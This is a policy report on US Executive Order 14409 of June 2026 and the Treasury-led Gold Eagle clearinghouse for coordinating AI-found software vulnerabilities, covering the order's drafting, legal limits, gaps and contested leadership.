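# Executive Order 14409 and the Gold Eagle vulnerability clearinghouse

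## Why AI-found software flaws led to a federal order

In Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", signed on June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump directed US federal agencies to prepare for AI models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An executive order creates no new law or funding, so the agencies must carry this one out with existing funds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out this gap to Congress. In section 2(d), Trump told the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm the country, such as banks, hospitals, and power and water utilities. The White House launched the clearinghouse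 on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, as Gold reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

The order followed two months of argument inside the administration, mostly about one AI model and what it could do to ordinary software.

### How a flaw travels from finder to fix

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or technique that uses the mistake, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. In early 2026, an AI model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw was in how the library checks certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. The model then built an exploit that would let an attacker forge a certificate and set up a fake bank site that looked genuine. The library's maintainers have since released a patch.

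That flaw now has a number, CVE-2026-5194. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalog that gives each flaw a year and a serial number so that a bank, its software supplier and its regulator know they are discussing the same one. A nonprofit called MITRE runs the catalog with money from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) describes how much depends on that arrangement. In April 2025 MITRE warned its advisory board that the money had run out and that work would stop the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last minute.

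Between the discovery and the catalog entry, most professional finders follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reproduces the flaw to confirm it, then reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker confirms the problem, judges its severity, writes and tests a patch, and releases it, often with a public advisory and a CVE number. The patch protects only users who install it. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days from discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, for about 45 days from the patch, so that users have time to update before attackers learn where to look.

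Software projects often have very few people to handle these reports. Volunteers frequently maintain open-source code, which anyone may read, use and change. OpenAI cites an estimate that such code underlies 70 to 90 percent of modern software. In 2021, one bug in an open-source component left hundreds of millions of devices open to attack. Private reporting with long deadlines depended on reports coming in slowly, which they did because finding serious flaws took rare skill.

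Reports of software flaws were already arriving quickly before the events that led to the order. GitHub hosts the code of many open-source projects. Between March 1 and March 24, 2026, maintainers there received about 5,200 private reports of flaws, eight times the usual rate, according to American Banker. Madison Ficorilli, a senior security manager at GitHub, told a conference that month that the quality of the information was falling as the volume rose, and that curating CVE data took five to eight times as long as it once had.

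### What changed in April 2026

On April 7 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks it had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's own developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the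 machine.

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan for using the model while keeping it out of attackers' hands. The company gave access to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to scan their own and open-source systems before other AI developers built comparable models.

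Anthropic published the first results on May 22 in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them rated high or critical by the model. Independent security firms, and in a small number of cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. Of these, 90.6 percent were real flaws, and 62.4 percent deserved the high or critical rating. More than a third of the checked findings were therefore either false or overstated, and it takes a person to find out which. By November 2, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings in open-source software, according to the company's disclosure dashboard (2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of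 patches for 629.

In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. His complaint about missing details is fair for the partners' 10,000 flaws, a total nobody outside the project could check at the time. But results from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, are evidence against his first claim. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous best model, though it is unclear how much harder its engineers looked the second time. The question mattered less to the government than it might seem, because if other models were just as capable, holding back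 one of them gained very little time.

By May 5, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) was describing another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as a match for Mythos. OpenAI followed Glasswing with its own program, Daybreak, which offers help with finding and fixing flaws to groups that include local governments, community banks, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers. On June 22 it added *Patch the Planet* (2026), a joint effort with the security firm Trail of Bits in which engineers review the AI's findings and help write patches. More than 30 open-source projects signed up, including cURL, Go and Python. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both said that finding flaws used to be the hard part, but that the people who must check and fix them now cannot keep up.

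Several panels at the March conference where Ficorilli spoke warned that CVE, the public catalog, was also under severe strain from aging infrastructure, funding fights and the rush of AI-found flaws, American Banker reported. Katie Noble, a director at Intel who sits on the CVE program's board, said there that attackers now need only days or hours to turn a known flaw into a working attack, down from months or years. That puts pressure on the 90-day convention, which protects users only if no attacker finds the same flaw first.

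When the same few maintainers receive thousands of new reports, some of them duplicates and some of them wrong, there is an obvious case for an intermediary. Anthropic made that case in its April announcement, suggesting that an independent third-party body that brought together companies and government might be best placed to do the work in the long term. Trump's order instead put the work inside the government, under the Treasury.

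### Why the Treasury and the banks came in early

The Treasury was an unusual choice, because a wave of software flaws was officially a matter for CISA and the National Cyber Director. The Treasury manages the government's finances and looks after the stability of the financial system. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps infrastructure operators protect theirs. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and secures the government's most sensitive systems. The National Cyber Director heads a White House office of about 85 staff, which Congress created in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across all of these agencies.

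A week before the Mythos announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice President JD Vance had already questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies about the safety of their models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026). On April 7, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the chief executives of the largest banks to the Treasury's headquarters. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Regulators class all the banks involved as systemically important, and people familiar with the meeting took Powell's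 presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system as a whole.

Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reported that financial institutions had warned that advanced models could expose the Federal Reserve's payment systems. Fedwire, the best known of these, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Private alternatives lack the capacity to take over all of that traffic, so an attack that disabled Fedwire could stall much of the economy. Banks and the Treasury had been working for years on ways to move money during such an outage, which helps explain why Bessent saw the danger sooner than officials responsible for cybersecurity in general.

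Bessent also had to deal with a political dispute. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Trump had told all agencies to stop using its products. The government's best source on the new threat was therefore a company it had blacklisted and was facing in court. On April 17 he joined a meeting between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Both sides hoped to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from everything else, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the Treasury was among the agencies that wanted access to Mythos. Wiles did not usually handle AI policy, but she was receptive to Bessent's concerns about the banks, which gave the company a way back to working with the government.

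### The drafts, the canceled signing and the signature

Any order would be a change of direction for Trump, who had revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office. Biden's order had required developers to give the government the results of their safety tests. By late April 2026, Trump's staff were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for oversight. The National Cyber Director's office was discussing a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. One source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that this plan was older than Mythos. On May 4, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group of executives and officials, along with a possible government review of new models. Two days later, Kevin Hassett, director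 of the National Economic Council, said models would go through a process before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). On May 7, *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that several drafts were in circulation, with no agreement on which would reach the president.

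The text that did reach him was much milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. Most of the seven-page draft, which PPC Land (2026) reviewed after it leaked, concerned the government's own defenses. It directed the Treasury to form the clearinghouse within 30 days with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. It also invited developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and it explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

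The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing on Thursday, May 21, but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already in the air. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and still influential, had called the president that morning. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), he reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime in practice, slow American companies down and hand China the lead. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. One source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation". Another, from the tech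 industry, said companies had also asked what expertise the Treasury had in software flaws, since CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology normally led that work.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, both legal scholars, thought the cancellation was a mistake. They granted that 90 days is a lot to lose in a fast race and that a voluntary program can become the template for a compulsory one. But they argued that without an order, the government would keep getting access through back channels, on terms officials set case by case, and would have no orderly process ready when an AI-driven attack came. Trump also faced pressure from his own side. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing mandatory.

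The collapse also made public a dispute between Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported on May 22, in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, that Bessent had complained privately that Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system. Cairncross believed that the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). These accounts rest on anonymous officials, and a White House spokesperson insisted that the two men were working closely together. In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, Frazier (2026) partly blames Congress, which gave the Cyber Director a mission to coordinate but few powers to carry it out. A director in that position depends on the president's confidence, and Bessent seems to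 have had more of it, though neither man got any warning that Trump would cancel the signing.

The administration revived the order within two weeks. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the revival to Wiles, who worked with Bessent and Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that their models would only grow more powerful and that it could not put the matter off forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday, June 1, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved a revised version that night, aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and he signed it that day.

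The signed order cut the window for early access from 90 days to 30 but otherwise "virtually mirrors" the earlier one, according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with the shorter window and said that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the sentence against licensing. That sentence was already in the May draft, so if they won it, they did so before the signing fell through. The Treasury kept the lead on the clearinghouse despite the industry's doubts about the department, with the same three partners and the same 30 days to set it up.

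## What the order requires, of whom and by when

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is the official text of the order. It fits on three pages and has five sections. In section 1, Trump sets out his policy but gives no instructions. Section 2 covers the defense of government and private computer systems, and it includes the provisions on the clearinghouse. Section 3 is about the most capable AI models, and section 4 is about prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 contains general legal clauses that limit the other four sections.

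Sections 2 to 4 of the order contain nine instructions. Five were due within 30 days of signing, by July 2, 2026, and three within 60 days, by August 1. The ninth, on prosecutions, has no deadline.

The Secretary of War heads the Department of Defense, which Trump gave the second name "Department of War" in September 2025. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget, and the Office of Personnel Management oversees federal hiring. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the Commerce Department. The Committee on National Security Systems sets security policy for government computers used for intelligence, military command and similar work. A Binding Operational Directive is an instruction from CISA that civilian federal agencies must follow. A covered frontier model is an AI model that the NSA director has determined exceeds a threshold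 of cyber capability.

| Section | Responsible official | Who else must have a say | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | Nobody named | Prioritize the cyber defense of National Security Systems | July 2 |
| 2(b) | Secretary of War | Nobody named | Prioritize the cyber defense of the department's own systems | July 2 |
| 2(c) | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the CISA director | Consult the OMB director, the national security adviser and the National Cyber Director | Release Binding Operational Directives and other guidance to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems; start or expand programs that improve AI-enabled defensive tools; and ease access to security tools for agencies, state and local authorities and infrastructure operators | July 2 |
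| 2(d) | Treasury Secretary | Consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA director (acting for the Secretary of War) and the CISA director (acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security) | Form the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | July 2 |
| 2(e) | OMB director | Coordinate with the National Cyber Director and the CISA director | Determine whether any federal grant programs have money for applicants developing advanced AI vulnerability detection | July 2 |
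| 2(f) | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Nobody named | Expand hiring and placement of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | August 1 |
| 3(a) | Treasury Secretary; Secretary of War, through the NSA director; Secretary of Homeland Security, through the CISA director | Consult the White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology assistant; and the Commerce Secretary, through the NIST director | Develop and maintain a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and set the threshold for a covered frontier model | August 1 |
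| 3(b) | The same three as in 3(a) | The same as in 3(a) | Design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to covered frontier models | August 1 |
| 4 | Attorney General | Nobody named | Prioritize enforcement of the laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and other criminal laws, against people who use AI to break into computers | None |

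Some of these tasks are much easier to check than others. Anyone could see on July 2 whether CISA had released a new directive. Sections 2(a), 2(b) and 4 tell officials to "prioritize" work, which is harder to check because an official can claim to have done so without producing anything. OMB could complete its task under section 2(e) by reporting that no grant money was available. Because the testing process in section 3(a) is classified, outsiders can't confirm for themselves that it exists.

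Two of the deadlines are also out of order. Section 2(c) gave CISA until July 2 to help hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But the officials responsible for defining a covered frontier model had until August 1. CISA could therefore meet its deadline without giving anyone access to such a model.

### Section 2(d), phrase by phrase

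The clearinghouse's whole mandate is one 86-word sentence, under which the Treasury Secretary "shall form" it. Bessent therefore had to form the clearinghouse, but nobody has a written duty to maintain it. Section 3(a), by contrast, requires the responsible officials to "develop and maintain" their testing process. The end of the mandate describes a body already at work, one that "coordinates" and "discovers", so Bessent could not have complied just by naming and announcing the clearinghouse. The mandate does not specify who runs the clearinghouse from day to day, so he could form it and leave another agency to run it.

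Bessent must act "in consultation with" the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. He has to ask for their views, but he does not need them to agree, and they do not share command. Trump could have assigned the work jointly, as he did in section 3, where he gave a single duty to the heads of three departments. In section 2(e) he used "in coordination with", which in government drafting usually means working together more closely than consulting.

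*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes this arrangement because much of the government's technical knowledge of cybersecurity sits in the offices that Bessent only has to consult. The arrangement also departs from the administration's own plans. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* points out that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a similar center for sharing information about AI threats, with the Department of Homeland Security among its leaders. The White House kept the choice of the Treasury during the almost two weeks between the canceled signing and the signature, so it does not look like an oversight. Besides the shorter window for early access, the only notable change from the May draft that the lobbying firm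 BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) is that the White House added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted in section 3.

Bessent has the lead, but he cannot use the order to make the NSA lend him analysts or CISA hand over its vulnerability reports, because under section 5(a) the order does not affect the legal authority of any department or its head. If either agency refuses, he has to persuade it or go to Trump.

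The order does not define "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", and "AI" could refer to flaws that AI finds, flaws in AI systems, or the use of AI to do the work. The Congressional Research Service describes a center for information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", but section 2(d) refers simply to "software vulnerabilities", so a flaw that a person finds by hand in an ordinary accounting program would qualify. Section 2(d) does not mention threats, such as which criminal groups are attacking which companies, so it does not require the clearinghouse to share that kind of information, which other organizations already do.

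The clearinghouse is to work "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure", so companies in those two groups can decline to take part. Section 2(d) does not name open-source maintainers, commercial software makers or independent security researchers, although the clearinghouse needs their help. For example, when an AI company finds a flaw in a cryptography library that a bank uses, the library's maintainers look after the code, not the AI company or the bank. Nothing prevents the unnamed groups from taking part, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reports that at the July launch the White House credited "open-source software partners" with helping to build Gold Eagle.

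The sentence ends with the clearinghouse's functions:

- It coordinates and deconflicts scanning for vulnerabilities. Deconfliction means arranging who scans which software, so that effort is not duplicated.
- It discovers vulnerabilities and validates them, which means checking that each one is real and that someone can reproduce it.
- It coordinates and prioritizes remediation, meaning repair, and the distribution of patches.

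Suppose two AI companies plan to scan the same video software. Under the first function, the clearinghouse would suggest that one of them scan something else. If the other company then reported a flaw, the clearinghouse would reproduce it to confirm it was real. It would then judge how urgent the flaw was compared with others, contact the people who could write a patch, and help get that patch to the hospitals and banks that use the software.

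The clearinghouse must discover and validate vulnerabilities itself, but it only coordinates other people's work on the rest. Discovery is the more demanding of the two tasks, because a body that searches for flaws needs skilled staff and capable models, while one that only receives reports needs much less. Section 2(d) does not require the clearinghouse to repair anything, nor does it empower the clearinghouse to make software makers do so. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) likewise describes Gold Eagle as mainly a way to coordinate companies, without directing them to fix flaws. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, goes further than the order's text and describes a clearinghouse that will "identify and remediate software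 vulnerabilities at scale".

The list omits two ordinary steps in handling a flaw, deduplication and publication. Deduplication means merging several reports of the same flaw into one, which matters a great deal when several AI models scan the same code. The order also sets no rule for when the public should learn of a flaw, and it doesn't mention the 90-day convention or the CVE catalog. Whoever runs the clearinghouse has to decide how to handle both steps.

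### What legal force the order has

*Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on powers that Congress has delegated. Trump opened this one by invoking "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" without citing a specific statute, so each official has to carry out the task with powers that the office already holds. CISA can do this easily because it could issue Binding Operational Directives before the order. The Treasury's task is harder, since section 2(d) cites no law that lets the department manage software flaws in hospitals or power utilities. Voluntary participation largely avoids the problem, because the Treasury needs no special power to work with companies that agree to it.

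The order places no duty on private companies. An AI company that never contacts Gold Eagle does not violate the order, and neither does a bank that refuses to share its scanning results. The order does not change any duties companies have under other laws to report incidents or secure their systems. Section 4 creates no new crimes, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes, but it directs prosecutors to prioritize certain existing ones.

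Federal officials must obey the order, but under section 5(c) it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. A utility counting on help by July 2, for example, could not sue the Treasury for being late. There is no penalty for missing a deadline, though Trump can press or dismiss the officials who report to him, and Congress can question them and control their funding.

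Courts can still review some of what agencies do under the order, despite section 5(c). The Supreme Court has held that a president's own actions cannot be challenged under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. But according to Richards, people can use the act to challenge what an agency does to carry out an executive order, and a court can set that action aside if it conflicts with a statute. A company harmed by the way the government implemented the order could therefore have a case, but it would have to rely on a law other than the order itself.

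The same limits apply to the reassurance that mattered most to the AI industry. In section 3(c) Trump wrote that "nothing in this section" authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new AI models. This prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme, but not from using a different law. The law firm Linklaters therefore goes too far when it calls the clause a legally effective ban in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, though it also warns that a president can revise or repeal an order very easily. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out that the president can still demand information from companies about commercial technology that bears on national security. By early July the government had already required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models, an episode that the Congressional Research Service lists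 among the administration's "other approaches" to AI.

### What the text leaves out

Section 5(b) makes all of this "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning money Congress has already approved. The only cost the order assigns is that of its own publication, which the Department of War must pay. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

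The lack of money matters more because other agencies already do similar work without enough funding. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity scores to entries in the CVE catalog. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, Sara Ann Brackett of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, calls the Treasury's assignment "puzzling". An inspector general had reported a week earlier that the database had too little funding and overlapping mandates, and CISA and NIST had already been duplicating each other's work on it. Brackett expected a third agency to add to the confusion unless the White House first settled who does what. The order does not do this, and Section 2(d) mentions neither the database nor any existing program for reporting flaws.

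The order contains no performance measures either. Trump did not specify how many flaws the clearinghouse should handle, how soon a patch should follow a report, or how many hospitals and banks should benefit. He did not ask Bessent to report to him or to Congress. Evaluators can check whether Gold Eagle exists and performs the functions in section 2(d), but the order sets no standard for how well it should perform them.

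The most serious gap is in protection for the information that companies send in. When developers give the government early access to a model under section 3(b), the order calls for "appropriate" protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, along with limits on use and disclosure. Section 2(d) has no such list, although a collection of unpatched flaws in banks and power utilities would be very valuable to an attacker. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive data in federal systems could make those systems a target. The order also leaves open whether the NSA, an intelligence agency, may use a reported flaw before the software's maker has fixed it.

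Two days after the signing, Arnold & Porter asked whether companies that share information would be protected from lawsuits and public requests for government records, and what other protections would apply. K&L Gates found on July 29, two weeks after the launch, that the administration had published no guidance on how companies could take part, how it would keep their information confidential or how it would set priorities. The lack of guidance gives companies a stronger reason to hesitate than any doubt about the Treasury's expertise, because they cannot take back the details of a flaw after sharing them.

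The clearinghouse has no end date and can continue for as long as a president wants it and an agency can pay for it. Trump or any later president could also end it by signing a new order, as Trump did with Biden's AI order, and no law would require a replacement.

### How two official summaries differ from the text

Many people will know the order only through a summary, and the two main government summaries differ in emphasis. The White House wrote in its fact sheet that the order "establishes" the clearinghouse, suggesting that signing the order was enough to create it. The fact sheet omitted all the deadlines and did not name the Treasury, the NSA or CISA, so readers could not tell from it who was responsible for the clearinghouse or when it was due.

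The Congressional Research Service listed tasks with agencies and dates, which the fact sheet did not. But it listed the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA together for the clearinghouse. An introductory note explains that the lead agency comes first, though the entry itself doesn't show that the other three only give advice. BGR went further and wrote that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA "set up" the clearinghouse. The Congressional Research Service also omitted the Treasury from its entry on testing AI models, although the Treasury Secretary is the first official named in section 3.

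Both summaries also overstate the grants task in section 2(e), which only requires OMB to determine whether any grant funding exists. The White House described the task as identifying "funding opportunities", and the Congressional Research Service described it as identifying grant funding.

The White House and the Congressional Research Service differ most on the voluntary approach. The White House presented it as a strength and stressed that there would be no licensing. Its paraphrase of section 3(c) dropped the words "in this section", which makes that promise sound broader than it is. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that gaps would remain if major AI developers declined to take part, and suggested that Congress consider whether to make some testing mandatory.

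## Forming the clearinghouse and deciding who runs it

Bessent had until July 2 to form the clearinghouse. The White House announced it on July 14, which was 42 days after Trump signed the order and 12 days after the deadline.

He may still have formed it on time without announcing it. The White House (2026) wrote in its launch release that Gold Eagle had "already begun" to take in flaws and rank them by urgency, and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* called the clearinghouse "already operative". The work must therefore have started before July 14, but neither account gives a date.

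The limited outside evidence suggests that the clearinghouse started after the July 2 deadline. *Found fast, fixed slow*, an opinion article by HackerOne that CyberScoop published in the following week, gives advice on designing the clearinghouse and treats the basic choices as still open. HackerOne runs flaw-reporting programs and was a launch partner in OpenAI's Patch the Planet, so it was better placed than most companies to hear of a clearinghouse already at work. The law firm Steptoe likewise wrote in *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* that the clearinghouse "finally took shape" on July 14. Section 2(d) did not require Bessent to publish anything, so an unannounced start by July 2 remains possible, though nobody has produced evidence of one.

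### What was running on July 14

Officials told reporters by phone on the day of the launch that Gold Eagle could receive and check reports of flaws, but that its staff had not finished the system for sending information out.

| Function in section 2(d) | State on July 14, according to officials |
|---|---|
| Coordinate and deconflict scanning | Partly begun: the White House wrote that Gold Eagle had started to "coordinate scanning verifications", but an official on the call spoke of deconfliction in the future tense |
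| Discover vulnerabilities | Planned, with the help of closed AI models |
| Validate vulnerabilities | Under way |
| Coordinate and prioritize repair | Under way, with a joint team of industry and government engineers |
| Coordinate and prioritize the distribution of patches | Unfinished: staff were still building a system to share details of flaws without leaks |

"Scanning verifications" is vague and may mean only that staff double-check flaws that someone else's scan found. Neither the release nor the reports of the call include a count of the flaws Gold Eagle had received, confirmed or helped to fix. The White House wrote that its partners had built the system with the government's "existing authorities and resources", so the launch brought no new money.

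Reports come in through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform that the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) runs at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

Section 2(d) does not mention open-source projects, but officials emphasized them at the launch. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Gold Eagle would focus heavily on open-source software, and that Cairncross had called its developers "important partners". A senior official promised them the administration's "full support", according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Neither report mentions any money or staff for the projects' maintainers, who are short of both. Many commercial products contain open-source code, and few of their makers keep a record of which code they used, so a single flaw can go unnoticed in many products.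 After the 2021 flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected software.

A senior official also said that Gold Eagle would look for flaws using closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private and control who may use them. The official gave Mythos as an example. A month earlier, the administration had forced Anthropic to take Mythos and a related model, Claude Fable 5, offline over security worries, and it had relented only some weeks later. Gold Eagle's search for flaws therefore depends partly on Anthropic, which is free to stop cooperating.

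### Who takes part

The White House credited open-source groups and infrastructure companies with building the system but named none of them. It also did not identify the AI companies contributing models or staff. Cybersecurity Dive's launch report names only Anthropic, which had said it would take part. That statement does not show what, if anything, Anthropic has since contributed to Gold Eagle.

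The Software Engineering Institute's role is better documented, because both officials and the institute have described it. Officials said on the press call that the institute had helped to build the intake platform. A month later Paul Ruggiero, an editor at the institute, told Cybersecurity Dive that the platform would use automation and AI to rank reports before passing them to CERT/CC. Several large companies have joined private programs with a similar purpose, such as Akrites and Athena, but this does not show that they also work with Gold Eagle.

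A public list of participants would tell attackers whose accounts to break into, but without one, outsiders cannot judge how much duplicate scanning Gold Eagle could prevent. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security and a longtime specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers elsewhere in the world will go on scanning whatever they like and reporting to maintainers directly. Gold Eagle can do very little about that with five participants, but a good deal if it includes most of the AI industry.

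Shane Barney, a former chief information security officer at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, expected industry participation to be one of the biggest challenges. He said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies knew little about what protection they would get in return for reporting a flaw, and might be most hesitant to report flaws that had no fix yet.

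### Whether the Treasury or CISA should lead

In its release, the White House listed itself, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) and the Department of War side by side, without putting any one department in charge. It left out the NSA, although the order requires Bessent to consult the NSA's director. In their coverage of the press call, The Record wrote that the Treasury housed Gold Eagle with support from the other departments, and CyberScoop wrote that the Treasury would manage it.

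A month later, it was less clear who ran the clearinghouse. On August 14 CISA published a fact sheet that described Gold Eagle as "a software capability" for taking in, validating and deduplicating reports of flaws found with AI, and said it was helping to run the clearinghouse. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reported that CISA and the Treasury had launched this capability, while GovCIO Media & Research gave CISA the main credit and described the Treasury as its collaborator. In September the law firm Wiley named both among the clearinghouse's managers in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

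These accounts are compatible if officials use the name for both a clearinghouse that the Treasury leads and software that works inside VINCE. CISA sponsors VINCE, so CISA and CERT/CC probably do much of the daily work, even though the order only required Bessent to ask for CISA's advice.

Moussouris thinks the Treasury is the wrong leader because this kind of work "succeeds or fails on trust". A researcher who reports an unpatched flaw has to trust the recipient to keep it secret and get it to the right people. Researchers, maintainers and software makers have trusted CERT/CC for decades and have working relationships with CISA. Moussouris said the Treasury has "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships".

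Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, objects on different grounds. Congress gave CISA the job of warning the country about software flaws, he said, and Trump then hollowed out the agency, ended an important mechanism for working with industry and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. Stamos would restaff CISA and rebuild those relationships instead of recreating its function elsewhere.

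The argument for the Treasury begins with its ties to large banks. These banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, as Cybersecurity Dive noted, so they encountered many AI-found flaws early. They had also worked with the Treasury for years on how to move money during a payment system outage. And Bessent had shown in the spring that he could get the president to act, which helps a voluntary program with no budget of its own.

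All of this makes banks sensible first participants, but it explains much less well why the Treasury should coordinate software repairs in hospitals and water plants, where the department has no comparable history. Bessent's statement at the launch was about financial institutions and "the integrity of the U.S. financial system", and he named no other sector. CISA, by contrast, had helped lead the response to Log4j, a flaw that affected nearly every kind of organization.

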